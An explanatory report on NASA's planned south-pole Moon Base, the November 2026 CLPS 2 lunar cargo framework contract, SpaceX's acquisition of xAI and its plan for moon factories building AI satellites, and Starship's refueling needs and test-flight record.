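# SpaceX, NASA's moon base contracts and Musk's plan for AI satellite factories on the moon

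## Background on NASA's moon base and SpaceX's AI business

On 7 November 2026 NASA, the US space agency, named SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk runs, as one of eight companies that may compete for orders to carry cargo to the moon. The orders could total $10 billion over the next decade, and the cargo would supply a base near the moon's south pole where NASA wants astronauts to live and work. Separately, before it sold shares to the public in 2026, SpaceX told investors that it intends to build factories on the moon. They would turn local raw material into satellites for AI computing, using chips shipped from Earth. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) compares the two plans. The plans have different aims, but both need heavy transport, electricity on the surface and a steady link to Earth.

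News of these plans comes from speeches, filings, contracts and test flights, some of which deserve much more trust than others. It helps to ask what NASA or SpaceX has promised, what anyone has ordered or funded, and what anyone has shown to work. A company can hold a place in a $10 billion contract without receiving any orders, and even a firm order can depend on a machine that has never flown.

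### NASA's Moon Base

In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told NASA to prioritize landing astronauts on the moon in 2028 and establishing an outpost there by 2030. NASA presented its response on 24 March 2026 at "Ignition", a day-long event at its Washington headquarters. Jared Isaacman, who had become NASA's administrator only months earlier, announced a permanent base on the surface, called Moon Base. To free money and hardware for it, NASA paused Gateway, a small space station it had planned to put into orbit around the moon. Contractors had already built a sizable part of Gateway, according to Astronomy's *NASA’s $30B plan to build a Moon base* (2026).

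Moon Base is part of Artemis, NASA's program for returning astronauts to the moon. In April 2026 the Artemis II crew flew around the moon without landing, the first people to make the trip since 1972. NASA plans to test landing craft in Earth orbit on Artemis III in 2027 and attempt a moon landing on Artemis IV in 2028.

Dates like these have often been missed. The Space Review's *Igniting a new vision for NASA* reports that President George W. Bush stood in the same auditorium in January 2004 and promised to return humans to the moon by 2020. Bush's deadline fell well after his time in office. Isaacman set his early milestones within the current president's term, so he may have to answer for missing them.

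### Why the south pole

Most places on the moon get about 14 Earth days of sunlight followed by about 14 of darkness. A solar-powered machine has to get through the severe cold of that night on stored energy. Near the poles, the sun circles low along the horizon because the moon's axis is almost upright relative to the sun. Some high ground there gets sunlight for much of the year, while the floors of some deep craters never get any.

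NASA wants a base site with both long sunlight and dark craters. Dezeen's *NASA says "living and working on the moon will become reality"* reports, from the agency's account of the site, that the longer sunlight suits solar power. The dark craters may hold ice, which a crew could drink as water or convert into rocket fuel. NASA's *Moon Base* (2026) names Shackleton Crater, which is more than twice as deep as the Grand Canyon, as a leading target. How much ice lies there, and in what form, is still unknown. NASA plans to send a rover, VIPER, to map the water's location and concentration, and no one can count on the ice as a supply until those measurements are available.

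The same low sun makes the site awkward to build on because it casts long shadows, and every new structure adds another. Temperatures range from about 54°C in sunlit places to −203°C in the permanently dark craters. NASA's *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026), a planning document for companies and foreign partners, includes among its first-phase targets a power system that generates and stores 5 kilowatts and survives more than 120 hours of darkness. Five kilowatts, enough to run two or three electric kettles, is a sensible first step for a small outpost but far less than a factory would need.

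Everywhere on the moon, gravity is about one sixth of the Earth's, and there is no air to slow moving objects or carry heat away from machines. Loose dust and broken rock, called regolith, cover the ground. The dust is highly abrasive and carries an electric charge, so it clings to equipment and damages it.

### Three phases and their price

NASA has divided the work into three phases. Carlos García-Galán, a former Gateway manager who now heads the Moon Base program, gave the first dates and the cost estimates at Ignition. NASA's Moon Base page has since changed some of those dates. The flight and cargo numbers come from the *User's Guide*.

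| Phase | Purpose | Dates given in March 2026 | Later dates | Launches | Landings | Cargo to the surface | Cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable landings, experiments, site surveys | 2026–2028 | Until 2029 | 25 | 21 | About 4 tonnes | $10 billion |
| 2 | First power, communications and logistics; recurring crew visits | 2028–2031 | 2029–2032 | 27 | 24 | About 60 tonnes | $10 billion |
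| 3 | Habitats and a continuous human presence | From 2032 | From 2032 | 29 | 28 | About 150 tonnes | At least $10 billion |

The number of landings hardly changes between phases, but the average cargo per landing grows from roughly 190 kilograms in the first phase to 2.5 tonnes in the second and more than 5 tonnes in the third. About 70% of all the cargo arrives in the third phase. NASA therefore needs much bigger landers than those flying today. The target in the guide is two tonnes per cargo lander in the first phase, five in the second and eight in the third.

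NASA is relying on SpaceX and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, to deliver the heaviest pieces of the base. They would use cargo versions of the landers they are developing to carry astronauts under NASA's Human Landing System program. Neither company had yet made a soft landing on the moon when Scientific American's *NASA unveils its first moon base rovers and landers* was published in May 2026. Phase 1 is therefore partly a test of the suppliers. Good Morning America said its purpose was to show that the technology works and that the private companies can deliver what NASA is paying them for.

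Within months, NASA moved the end of phase 1 from 2028 to 2029 and the end of phase 2 from 2031 to 2032. Phase 3 is still due to start in 2032, which leaves no slack between phases 2 and 3. Sources also give different years for the base as a whole. The executive order gives 2030 for an outpost, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* (Dinner, 2026) described a base for astronauts by 2032, and Scientific American's *NASA unveils ambitious new moon base plans* gave 2036 for a permanent human presence. The years differ partly because they refer to different milestones. An outpost in 2030 would consist of early phase 2 equipment, while NASA plans to start assembling permanent quarters in 2032 and hopes to have people there permanently in 2036.

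Bloomberg Government's *NASA to Spend $20 Billion on Moon Base, Create Mars Craft* (2026) reported a cost of $20 billion over seven years, while most other accounts give about $30 billion over a decade or so. García-Galán's estimates probably explain the difference. Phases 1 and 2 total $20 billion and last about seven years, and phase 3 adds at least $10 billion. NASA's Ignition press release and Moon Base page don't give a cost for the base, and both totals come from what officials said at the event.

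There are reasons to treat $30 billion as a minimum. García-Galán said "at least" when estimating the third phase, which is also the heaviest and furthest off. A NASA release put the cost of designing, developing and building the International Space Station at more than $100 billion. Artemis has already cost roughly the same, Wattles reported for CNN in mid-2026 in *NASA makes moves to dodge costly delays*. A station and a moon base are too different for the comparison to prove much about the final cost, but it would be remarkable to build an outpost on the moon for a third of the price of one in low orbit.

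Orders so far cover a small part of the plan. In May 2026 NASA awarded contracts worth over $1 billion for rovers and for drones that will survey possible sites. At the end of June it added about $590 million for four robotic cargo missions by Astrobotic, Firefly and Intuitive Machines. Excluding the November awards, these contracts total around a sixth of the phase 1 estimate. Wattles called the funding picture for the rest "fuzzy". A 2025 tax and spending law gave NASA about $10 billion over six years, but Congress reserved much of it for particular purposes, including some $2.6 billion for the Gateway station, which NASA has now shelved. Isaacman argued at Ignition that NASA's overall budget is large enough and that the agency only has to concentrate it.

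### The rivalry with China

Isaacman opened the Ignition event by talking about China, which he called a "real geopolitical rival" in the effort to land the next people on the moon. "They may be early, and recent history suggests we might be late," he said, according to The Space Review. China plans to start sending astronauts to the moon around 2030. Every Chinese robotic moon mission from the first orbiter in 2007 to Chang'e 6 in 2024 succeeded, so the concern is reasonable. Members of Congress from both parties also cite competition with China when they argue for lunar funding. The White House has asked for more money for the base while proposing to cut NASA's science budget by nearly half.

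The race with China explains NASA's hurry better than it explains the plan for a base. A single landing in 2028 would put astronauts on the moon before China does, without a habitat or power station. The case for staying depends on NASA's other reasons, which are science, preparation for Mars and an eventual lunar economy. NASA's hopes are closest to SpaceX's on the lunar economy.

### How a rocket company came to own an AI business

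SpaceX built its business on reusable rockets and Starlink, its satellite internet network. On 2 February 2026 it announced that it had acquired the AI developer xAI, which Musk had founded three years earlier, as Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Acquies xAI* (2026) reported. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and had earlier bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, so the deal put most of Musk's ventures other than his car company, Tesla, under one owner.

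SpaceX bought xAI with shares in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Asplund in *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra. The merged company had a reported value of $1.25 trillion. Asplund estimated that xAI and X together had annualized revenue of about $3.8 billion at the end of 2025, which makes the price about 65 times annual sales. He also saw a financial motive for the deal, because xAI's investors, who had put in another $20 billion in January, would be able to sell their stakes once SpaceX listed on the stock market. AFP's *xAI sees key staff exits, Musk promises moon factories* (2026) reported that half of xAI's founding team had left by 11 February.

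Through its merger with xAI, SpaceX gained data centers on the ground, mainly the Colossus complex in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company trains Grok. SpaceX now has a large need for computing of its own, and Musk based his public case for the merger on that need. In a memo on SpaceX's website, quoted by Scientific American, he wrote that AI now depends on data centers that need "immense amounts of power and cooling". He argued that satellites in constant sunlight would avoid the cost of electricity on Earth. Under the plan, SpaceX would launch up to one million satellites to serve as data centers, and xAI would be their first customer.

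Musk estimated in the memo that space would become the cheapest place to run AI computing within two to three years, or between early 2028 and early 2029. The Space Review reproduced the passage.

The same memo presented the moon as a later stage. Factories there would make satellites from lunar material, and an electromagnetic track, or mass driver, would launch them into space without rockets. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quoted Musk's intended scale as 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year. World electricity use averages between three and four terawatts. Even the low figure would mean adding more than a hundred times that amount every year, so the goal belongs to the distant future and is hardly a business plan in the usual sense.

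### From Mars to the moon

For most of SpaceX's history, Musk named Mars as the company's goal. In early 2025 he dismissed the moon as "a distraction", according to BGR's *Elon Musk Has Shifted SpaceX's Focus From Its Mars Base*. At the time, he planned to launch five uncrewed Starships to Mars in 2026 and the first crews in 2028. SpaceX is developing Starship, a large reusable rocket and spacecraft, for both the moon and Mars.

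On Sunday 8 February 2026, six days after the merger, Musk moved the moon ahead of Mars. He wrote on X that SpaceX had "already shifted focus to building a self-growing city on the Moon" (FOX 5 New York, *Musk says SpaceX shifting focus to 'self-growing city' on moon*, 2026). He thought the company could potentially do that in less than 10 years, whereas a city on Mars would take more than 20. He still planned to start on the Mars city in about five to seven years.

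Musk gave speed as his reason. Ships can leave for Mars only when the planets line up, every 26 months, and the trip takes six months. He said ships could launch to the moon every 10 days and arrive in two days, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Abandons Mars Priority*. On those numbers, a company gets nearly 80 chances to launch to the moon for each chance to launch to Mars. That is a strong argument for the moon if its engineers learn through repeated flights and failures.

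The argument from orbits was just as strong in early 2025, when Musk held the opposite view, so something else probably changed his mind. Pressure from NASA may have contributed. SpaceX had to deliver a lunar lander to the agency, Starship's test program had fallen behind, and NASA had recently asked both of its lander companies how they could go faster. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* raised these pressures but concluded that their part in the decision was unclear. The merger may also have contributed, since the memo of 2 February had just given the moon a role in the AI business that Mars does not have. Within days of the post, Musk was promising moon factories to xAI's staff.

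SpaceX shifted its focus to the moon about two months after the executive order and six weeks before Ignition. It had also told investors that it was aiming to land a ship there without a crew in March 2027, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account cited in a Reuters report that Countryman carried.

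## The November 2026 cargo contract

NASA announced the cargo contract on a Saturday, at an aerospace expo and air show at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. It is the second round, called CLPS 2, of Commercial Lunar Payload Services, which NASA set up in 2018 to buy robotic deliveries to the moon from companies. Some coverage made it sound like a purchase. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *NASA pushing for permanent moon base with $10b. cargo lander contract*, suggests that NASA was ordering $10 billion of landers. *NASA unveils $10B Moon base contract* (Baehr, 2026) uses the more accurate word "framework" and describes SpaceX and seven other companies as competing for future deliveries.

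Under a framework contract, NASA decides in advance which companies may sell to it and on what general terms, but not how much it will buy, from whom or at what price. With the announcement, SpaceX gained the right to bid for deliveries but received no delivery orders.

### From a place in the pool to a paid delivery

The procedure dates from the first CLPS contract. Several companies qualify, then compete for each mission separately. Spaceflight Now's *NASA picks nine companies to compete for commercial lunar lander missions* (2018) likened this to the way NASA was already buying rocket launches for its science satellites.

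It works in four steps:

1. NASA reviews applicants and admits some of them to a pool.
2. When NASA has cargo to send, it issues a request to the pool for that one delivery, with a destination and a deadline.
3. Companies that want the job submit bids. They decide for themselves how to get the cargo there.
4. NASA compares the bids, picks a winner and signs a task order, which is a purchase of that one delivery.

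Only the task order commits NASA to pay for a delivery. Thomas Zurbuchen, then NASA's head of science, said of the companies in 2018, "How they're going to bid that exactly is entirely up to them." The winner builds and operates the lander and chooses the rocket that launches it. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards Initial Moon Base Rover and Lander Contracts* describes the recent orders as firm fixed-price, which means the company must absorb the extra cost if the lander is more expensive to build than expected.

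In March 2026, for example, NASA sent the companies in the first pool a request, called CX-2, to deliver one or more astronaut rovers to the moon's south pole. The landers had to be ready in 2028 and have "proven heritage", according to an outline NASA published at the time. In May NASA signed two task orders with Blue Origin to deliver the rovers. According to its announcement, NASA agreed to pay $188 million for the two orders, and an option period worth another $280.4 million depends on Blue Origin's performance in the first phase.

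Blue Origin had not landed anything on the moon at that point, so NASA must have interpreted "proven heritage" loosely. The option limits the risk, because NASA committed to only 40% of the full price and can review the company's early work before deciding on the rest. It also means a signed order can end up worth much less than its largest published figure.

### What NASA wants to do differently

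Under the first contract, NASA could buy only a complete delivery. Isaacman called this "all or nothing" at a press conference on 7 November. He said it might be fine for one or two missions a year, but that NASA needed "the flexibility to move pieces around" as the number grew (Sunil, 2026, *NASA unveils $10 billion lunar contracts; Blue Origin, SpaceX among eligible companies*).

NASA's March outline of CLPS 2 gives a better idea of what he meant. NASA will still be able to order a complete delivery, but it could also take over a company's hardware and build it into a mission of its own. It could then presumably buy a lander from one supplier and a launch from another. That might suit SpaceX, which has far more experience launching spacecraft than landing them on the moon.

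NASA also plans to watch its suppliers more closely and work with them to make the missions more reliable, because of problems under the first contract. By the end of June 2026 companies had flown four missions under that contract, and only one was a complete success, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards More CLPS Contracts*. NASA had accepted a high risk of failure in return for low prices. That trade is reasonable for scientific instruments but worse for a base, where losing a single lander could mean losing the power supply and delaying everything that depends on it.

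Closer supervision will probably raise companies' bids, since their engineers will spend time answering NASA's questions instead of building landers. NASA also wants to send 10 robotic landers a year starting in 2027, but in June it had only five scheduled for that year. Doubling that number while tightening the checks will be difficult.

### What the $10 billion is

NASA may spend up to $10 billion under CLPS 2 across all eight companies over the contract's roughly ten years. An equal split would give each company $1.25 billion, or about $125 million a year. But NASA doesn't have to split the work equally, so one company could win most of the orders and another none.

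Even if SpaceX somehow won every order up to the ceiling, it would take in an average of $1 billion a year, a modest sum for a company that had paid $250 billion in shares for xAI nine months earlier. A landing contract may be worth more to SpaceX for the experience and its standing with NASA than for the revenue.

In its March outline, NASA was aiming for a cap of $6 billion, so the final ceiling of $10 billion is two thirds higher. The outline also included a ten-year period for placing orders and fifteen years for carrying them out. If NASA kept those terms, it can sign task orders until late 2036, and companies can fly the last of them as late as 2041. Some of the money could therefore pay for flights well after the date when NASA hopes to have people living on the moon.

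Congress still has to fund any orders NASA places under the higher ceiling, and funding for most of the base was unsettled in mid-2026. The ceiling shows how much NASA thinks it might order, which suggests that its plans for cargo grew a good deal between March and November.

Sunil reported that NASA also added $1.6 billion to the ceiling of the first CLPS contract that day, bringing it to $4.2 billion, to help with the base's first phase. That contract was due to run until November 2028, according to Space.com's 2019 article *NASA Picks SpaceX, Blue Origin and More to Join Private Moon Lander*. The two contracts therefore overlap for about two years. NASA can keep ordering early deliveries under the old one while it prepares the first CLPS 2 competitions, so SpaceX's rivals may well win more deliveries before anyone wins a CLPS 2 order.

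Aviation Week's *NASA Updates Moon Base Plan Spanning Rover to Rides* gives a larger total for the contracts announced in November, potentially more than $11 billion. That figure appears to combine the $10 billion ceiling with about $1.3 billion of launch orders that NASA placed on the same day. The ceiling is a maximum, whereas the $1.3 billion is for launches NASA has already ordered.

### The eight companies

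Xinhua's *NASA selects 8 companies for new lunar cargo delivery program* (2026) lists the companies that may bid:

- Blue Origin
- Firefly Aerospace
- Intuitive Machines
- ispace-U.S., the American arm of the Japanese company ispace
- Lockheed Martin
- Northrop Grumman
- SpaceX
- Voyager Technologies

Five of them were in the first CLPS pool. The newcomers are ispace-U.S., Northrop Grumman and Voyager. Astrobotic and Draper, which still have deliveries to fly under the first contract, are not on the list, even though NASA gave Astrobotic new work in June. It is unclear whether they applied.

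The list may not be final. In 2018 Zurbuchen said the first pool would change over time, and NASA enlarged it within a year. If NASA adds companies again, SpaceX could face more than seven competitors for later deliveries.

All eight are competing to provide transport, which Xinhua describes as managing, building and operating landers that carry NASA's science, technology and infrastructure to the moon. A company can't use a CLPS 2 order to sell NASA a habitat or a mine, and NASA isn't offering to pay for a satellite factory. SpaceX could still benefit indirectly, because a ship that can land a power station for NASA could also land SpaceX's own factory equipment.

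### What NASA bought on 7 November

NASA announced several purchases along with CLPS 2, and some news reports ran them together.

| Announcement | Companies | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLPS 2 deliveries | Eight, including SpaceX | Up to $10 billion | Right to compete; no delivery ordered |
| Launch orders | Blue Origin, Impulse Space, Arrow Science and Technology | About $1.3 billion combined | Ordered |
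| Delivery of the PROMISE rover | Blue Origin | $94 million, plus a $140 million option | Base amount awarded; option depends on performance |
| Launch of communications test satellites in 2028 | SpaceX | No figure given | Company selected |
| Parts for a small solar and communications tower | Several, including Honeybee Robotics | No figure given | Suppliers selected |

The largest purchase was $1.3 billion of orders from Blue Origin, Impulse Space and Arrow Science and Technology. NASA placed them through a separate program for buying launches, called Venture-Class Acquisition of Dedicated and Rideshare (VADR). A dedicated launch carries one customer's spacecraft, while a rideshare carries spacecraft from several customers on the same rocket.

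SatNews' *NASA Awards $1.3B in Lunar Launch Orders, Names Eight CLPS 2.0 Providers* (2026) calls these lunar launch orders, while Osmonbekov describes the work as testing communications with Earth, working out how to carry cargo to and from the moon, and surveying the ground with drones. Probably both are right, and NASA bought transport for missions with those purposes.

SpaceX wasn't one of the three companies, which is a little surprising because it launches more rockets than anyone else. It may still get some of the money. Impulse Space builds vehicles that move spacecraft between orbits, and Arrow prepares payloads for flight. Neither makes a rocket that can launch from the ground, so both will have to buy launches, and SpaceX is an obvious seller.

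NASA did pick SpaceX for one job that day. In 2028 a Starship is to launch satellites that will test technology for keeping astronauts in touch with mission controllers, Osmonbekov reported. This gives Starship a role in NASA's lunar plans, but SpaceX could do the job without landing on the moon, so it would not show that Starship can make a CLPS 2 delivery.

#### A Mars rover for the moon

NASA ordered only one new landing, from Blue Origin, which is to carry the rover PROMISE (Polar Rover for Observation, Mapping, and In-Situ Exploration) on its Blue Moon Mark 1 lander. PROMISE began as a working copy of the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance for tests on Earth. In June, Isaacman proposed that NASA adapt it for the moon. NASA wants it to start exploring the moon's south pole in late 2028, using a drill and instruments to look for water ice and other substances that evaporate easily.

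The rover has six wheels and runs on nuclear power. PROMISE will presumably get its electricity from the heat of decaying plutonium, as the Mars rovers do. That would let it keep working through the long lunar night and inside craters that sunlight never reaches, where a solar-powered rover would run down its batteries. It could therefore help determine whether a base can rely on the ice in those craters.

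Blue Origin will receive $94 million, and NASA can add $140 million if it is satisfied with the company's performance. Blue Origin seems to have a standard price, since the $234 million total is almost exactly half of what NASA agreed in May for two rover deliveries, with the same split between firm and optional parts. NASA appears to have placed the order under the first CLPS contract, because it was only just naming the CLPS 2 companies and would hardly have had time to hold a competition among them.

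#### A tower for power and communications

NASA also chose suppliers for a Mini-Communications and Solar Tower, or miniCAST. NASA wants to buy ready-made solar arrays, batteries and wireless power transfer equipment, according to Xinhua. Osmonbekov reported that the companies working on power generation and wireless transfer include Honeybee Robotics, which Blue Origin owns.

A tower is useful at the south pole because the sun stays low there, and a raised panel can catch light that hills and equipment would otherwise block. An antenna also reaches further from a height. Wireless power could let the tower supply machines in nearby shadow without cables across rough, dusty ground. Any large project on the moon, including SpaceX's factory, will have to solve the same problems. But miniCAST is a small first attempt, and NASA is still buying its parts.

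### SpaceX's record under the first contract

SpaceX has been in a CLPS pool before. NASA chose nine companies for the first contract in November 2018. A year later it added SpaceX, Blue Origin, Sierra Nevada Corporation, Ceres Robotics and Tyvak Nano-Satellite Systems, bringing the total to 14. All 14 were then "eligible to bid" on deliveries, according to a NASA release reproduced in Behind the Black's *NASA expands list of companies certified to bid*. At the time, NASA hoped to return astronauts to the moon by 2024.

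Seven years later, SpaceX still had not made a CLPS delivery. Astrobotic, Intuitive Machines and Firefly flew the first four missions. *NASA Awards More CLPS Contracts* lists five landings scheduled for 2027, by Firefly, Intuitive Machines, Draper and Blue Origin. The new orders of May and June 2026 also went to other companies. Blue Origin, which joined the pool on the same day as SpaceX, had orders by November 2026 to deliver the VIPER rover, the astronaut rovers and PROMISE.

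SpaceX's blank record may mean that it didn't bid, since companies in the pool can choose which competitions to enter. The early orders were a poor match for SpaceX because NASA wanted small landers to carry scientific instruments, while SpaceX was developing Starship, which is big enough to carry many such landers at once. SpaceX also had a much larger lunar project to work on after NASA hired it to develop a lander for astronauts.

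SpaceX has earned money from the program by launching other companies' landers. Its Falcon 9 rocket launched three of the first four CLPS landers, two for Intuitive Machines and one for Firefly, and the companies that won the deliveries paid SpaceX for the launches. SpaceX could keep doing this under CLPS 2, and judging by its record, this is its safest source of income from the contract. But these launches wouldn't give SpaceX any practice at landing heavy cargo on the moon, which its factory plan would require.

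CLPS 2 may suit Starship better because the average load per landing grows so much in the later phases of the base. SpaceX therefore has more reason to bid than it did in 2019, if the ship is ready and NASA trusts it.

### How many landings the ceiling could buy

Recent prices give a rough idea of what $10 billion could buy. On 30 June 2026 NASA announced four deliveries for late 2028. One company received $297.9 million for two landings, and two others received $144.2 million and $148.3 million for one each. The average is just under $148 million per landing.

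At that price the ceiling would pay for 67 landings, or six to seven a year over ten years. At Blue Origin's $234 million, including the option, it would pay for 42, or about four a year. Neither rate reaches the 10 landings a year NASA wants, although the first CLPS contract can pay for some of the early ones.

Kovac (2026) reported in *NASA unveils four new missions* that NASA's full plan for the base involves 73 landers. The first phase includes 21 of them, which leaves 52 for the period when CLPS 2 should be in full use. Those 52 would cost about $7.7 billion at the June average and $12.2 billion at Blue Origin's price. The ceiling is therefore about right for the number of landings NASA plans, which suggests that the agency made a similar calculation.

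However, the weight the landers can carry matters more than the number of landings. NASA wants to bring about 210 tonnes to the surface in the second and third phases. If CLPS 2 funded all of it, the contract ceiling would allow roughly $48,000 per kilogram. At June's prices, a lander carrying the first-phase average of 190 kilograms would cost nearly $780,000 per kilogram, about 16 times as much.

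This comparison is too harsh for two reasons. Some of the landers ordered in June may carry more than the average load, and NASA expects to send the heaviest pieces of the base on cargo versions of the astronaut landers, which it may buy under other contracts. Even so, NASA can't supply the base by ordering more of the same small landers, because it would run out of money before delivering most of the cargo.

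The $10 billion budget would be enough if suppliers could build much larger landers and charge about as much per trip as a smaller one costs today. NASA's target for the second phase is five tonnes per lander. If a company could land that much for the $234 million that Blue Origin now charges, the cost would fall to about $47,000 per kilogram, and 42 landings would deliver all 210 tonnes within the budget. SpaceX is relying on an even larger ship, and its chances of winning CLPS 2 orders depend largely on whether it can get that ship to the moon at a competitive price.

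## Starship as a cargo ship to the moon

Starship is two vehicles, one stacked on top of the other. The lower one, the Super Heavy booster, provides the thrust for the first few minutes. The upper one, which SpaceX also calls Starship or simply the ship, carries the payload into orbit. Both burn liquid methane with liquid oxygen. SpaceX wants to catch both with two mechanical arms on the launch tower so that it can fly them many times.

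SpaceX is developing a version of Starship with landing legs for the moon. A cargo model could land up to 100 tonnes (220,000 pounds), according to Exterra JSC's *Starship Development Accelerates Toward Lunar Missions*. NASA's target for the third phase of its base is only eight tonnes per cargo lander. NASA plans to send about 214 tonnes over all three phases, which would fill slightly more than two Starships.

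### The route to the surface

SpaceX would first launch a depot, a Starship that stores propellant in low Earth orbit. Tankers, which are Starships carrying propellant, would then dock with the depot, transfer their loads and return to Earth. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk* (2026) describes a plan to launch about once a week from pads in Texas and Florida. Once the depot is full, SpaceX would launch the lander, which would dock with the depot, fill its tanks and leave for the moon.

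By November 2026 the plan had become more complicated. Dinner (2026) reported in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* that on Artemis IV, a Starship lander would refuel in two separate orbits, one of them a "final tanking orbit". The final orbit is presumably the higher one. A ship that refuels on the way starts the rest of its trip with fuller tanks, but SpaceX then has to carry that propellant to the higher orbit.

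At the moon, the ship fires its engines to enter a low orbit. The astronaut version would wait there for Orion, NASA's crew capsule, while a cargo ship could continue without waiting. The moon has no air to slow a parachute, so the engines have to do all the braking. NASA describes a braking burn with two of the ship's Raptor engines before the final descent.

Rovers, batteries and other machines would probably have to ride about ten stories down the side of the ship to reach the ground. The lander is 171 feet (52 meters) tall, and its propellant tanks take up much of the lower part. Spaceflight Now reported that the astronaut version's outside elevator starts about 35 meters above the ground, and a cargo bay would probably sit at a similar height.

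### Why it has to refuel

A full ship holds roughly 1,200 tonnes of propellant, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2026). It burns nearly all of that carrying its payload to low Earth orbit. It must then change its speed by a total of about 6 kilometers per second to leave for the moon, enter orbit there and land.

The rocket equation gives the propellant this takes:

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

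Exhaust leaves a Raptor engine in space at about 3.7 kilometers per second. To change its velocity by 6 kilometers per second, a ship must therefore start with about five times its final mass. Landing each tonne on the surface, counting the ship itself, takes about four tonnes of propellant in Earth orbit.

Suppose the empty ship weighs 100 tonnes, a round number for illustration, and carries 100 tonnes of cargo. It lands at 200 tonnes, so it must leave Earth orbit with 800 tonnes of propellant. A single launch can bring up only a fraction of that, because the current design, Version 3, has a payload of up to 150 tonnes, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX, Blue Origin share new lunar landing profiles* (2025).

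Starship would need refueling in orbit to reach the moon even if it carried no cargo. If it reached orbit with 100 tonnes of spare propellant instead, it could change its speed by only 2.6 kilometers per second, and leaving for the moon takes about 3.1. A much smaller lander could make the trip without refueling, but SpaceX has chosen a large ship.

### How many tankers?

Nobody knows yet how many tanker flights a landing will take. The published estimates differ by a factor of about three.

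| Who made the estimate | When | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Reported November 2026 | Six to eight tankers |
| Jessica Jensen, SpaceX vice president | 2024 | "10-ish" refueling flights |
| NASA's inspector general | March 2026 | 10 to 20 tankers |
| NASA officials | Reported July 2026 | "In the high teens" |
| Charlie Precourt, member of NASA's safety advisory panel | Reported November 2026 | Up to 22 launches |

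Musk's and Precourt's figures come from Greenwood (2026), *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*. *The Mars Tax*, a Space Review essay critical of Starship, contrasts Jensen's figure with NASA officials' figure.

Much of the disagreement is over how much propellant each tanker can deliver. Filling a ship with 1,200 tonnes takes eight tankers if each delivers 150 tonnes, 12 at 100 tonnes and 20 at 60 tonnes. Deliveries could be that low if the ships are heavier than planned or some propellant evaporates. Musk's estimate is possible, but it assumes that Starship reaches its full payload and that SpaceX loses very little propellant in storage. The higher estimates allow for problems, which is reasonable for a process that no one has tried.

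The estimates are also for the astronaut lander, which must save enough propellant to take its crew back up to lunar orbit. A cargo ship can stay where it lands, but it carries a far heavier load down, so it's hard to say which would need more tankers.

### Tonnes in orbit for each tonne on the moon

To compare the cost of delivering cargo with other options, it's useful to have a single number for this overhead. Let r be the number of tonnes that must reach Earth orbit for each tonne landed on the moon. It counts cargo and propellant but leaves out the weight of the ships themselves:

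r = (propellant brought to orbit + cargo) ÷ cargo landed

If each landing needs ten tankers, and each launch lifts about as much as the lander delivers, 100 tonnes, then the tankers carry 1,000 tonnes of propellant to orbit and the lander carries 100 tonnes of cargo. That is 1,100 tonnes in orbit for 100 tonnes on the moon, so the ratio r is about 11. With 20 tankers, it would be about 21. This count excludes the depot because it could serve several landings.

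The rocket equation gave 800 tonnes of propellant for the same cargo, so r is 9. Ten tankers would therefore leave a modest allowance for evaporation and a reserve.

Bigger tankers would reduce the number of launches but would not change r much. Eight tankers carrying 150 tonnes each deliver 1,200 tonnes of propellant, which gives an r of 13. SpaceX would save a lot by making fewer flights, but it would still have to put about as much propellant into orbit.

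A partly empty lander has a much higher r, because most of the propellant moves the ship and not its load. A 100-tonne ship carrying only NASA's target of eight tonnes would still need 432 tonnes of propellant, giving an r of 55. Starship therefore makes sense for NASA only if the agency can combine its cargo into a few huge deliveries, but NASA has planned 73 landings, most of them small. SpaceX's own factory equipment might fill a ship more easily, and r is also useful for judging whether building satellites on the moon is worthwhile.

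### What the test flights have shown

Starship first flew with its booster in April 2023. SpaceX had completed 15 test flights by early December 2026, nine of them in 2025 and 2026.

| Flight | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 16 January 2025 | Booster caught; ship destroyed during ascent |
| 8 | March 2025 | Ship lost at nearly the same point, for a different reason |
| 9 | 27 May 2025 | Ship fell back out of control |
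| 10 | August 2025 | Successful |
| 11 | October 2025 | Successful; last flight of Version 2 |
| 12 | 22 May 2026 | First flight of Version 3; ship released mock satellites; booster broke apart |
| 13 | 24 July 2026 | Ship splashed down in the ocean |
| 14 | 28 September 2026 | Ship reached orbit for the first time |
| 15 | 13–14 November 2026 | Ship caught after 14 orbits; booster lost |

Starship's test flights went badly in the first half of 2025. Michigan Public's *SpaceX launches its Starship rocket on latest test flight* (2025) reported that controllers lost contact with the ship on Flight 7 as its engines went out. Two more failures followed before the successes of August and October, which were the last flights of the Version 2 design. By then, according to NASASpaceflight (2025), SpaceX had recovered and reused a booster, restarted an engine in space and brought a ship through the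 atmosphere intact. The restart is important for the moon because a lander has to light its engines several times on the way.

SpaceX then took seven months to launch Version 3, which it had planned to fly before the end of 2025. On the first flight, the ship did well, but the booster spun out of control over the Gulf of Mexico, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Starship Deploys Mock Satellites in Successful Test* (2026).

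After Flight 13, Musk announced that SpaceX would try to catch the ship on the next flight, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Targets First Starship Upper Stage Tower Catch for Flight 14* (2026), but SpaceX did not catch it until Flight 15. Flight 14 was instead meant to circle the Earth six times and release 26 Starlink satellites, as Kite (2026) reported in *Starship lifts off from South Texas on first attempt to circle Earth*. It was the first Starship to reach orbit, though Wall (2026), in *Starship just reached orbit for the 1st time*, noted that the rocket still had several important steps ahead.

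Flight 15 is the best result so far. The ship spent about 22 hours in space and returned to Texas, where the tower's arms caught it. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too, but its engines stopped too early on the way back, Greenwood reported, and the guidance system steered it out to sea, where it exploded on splashdown. Barker (2026) described the launch in *SpaceX Starship blasts off from Texas as Super Heavy rocket explodes*.

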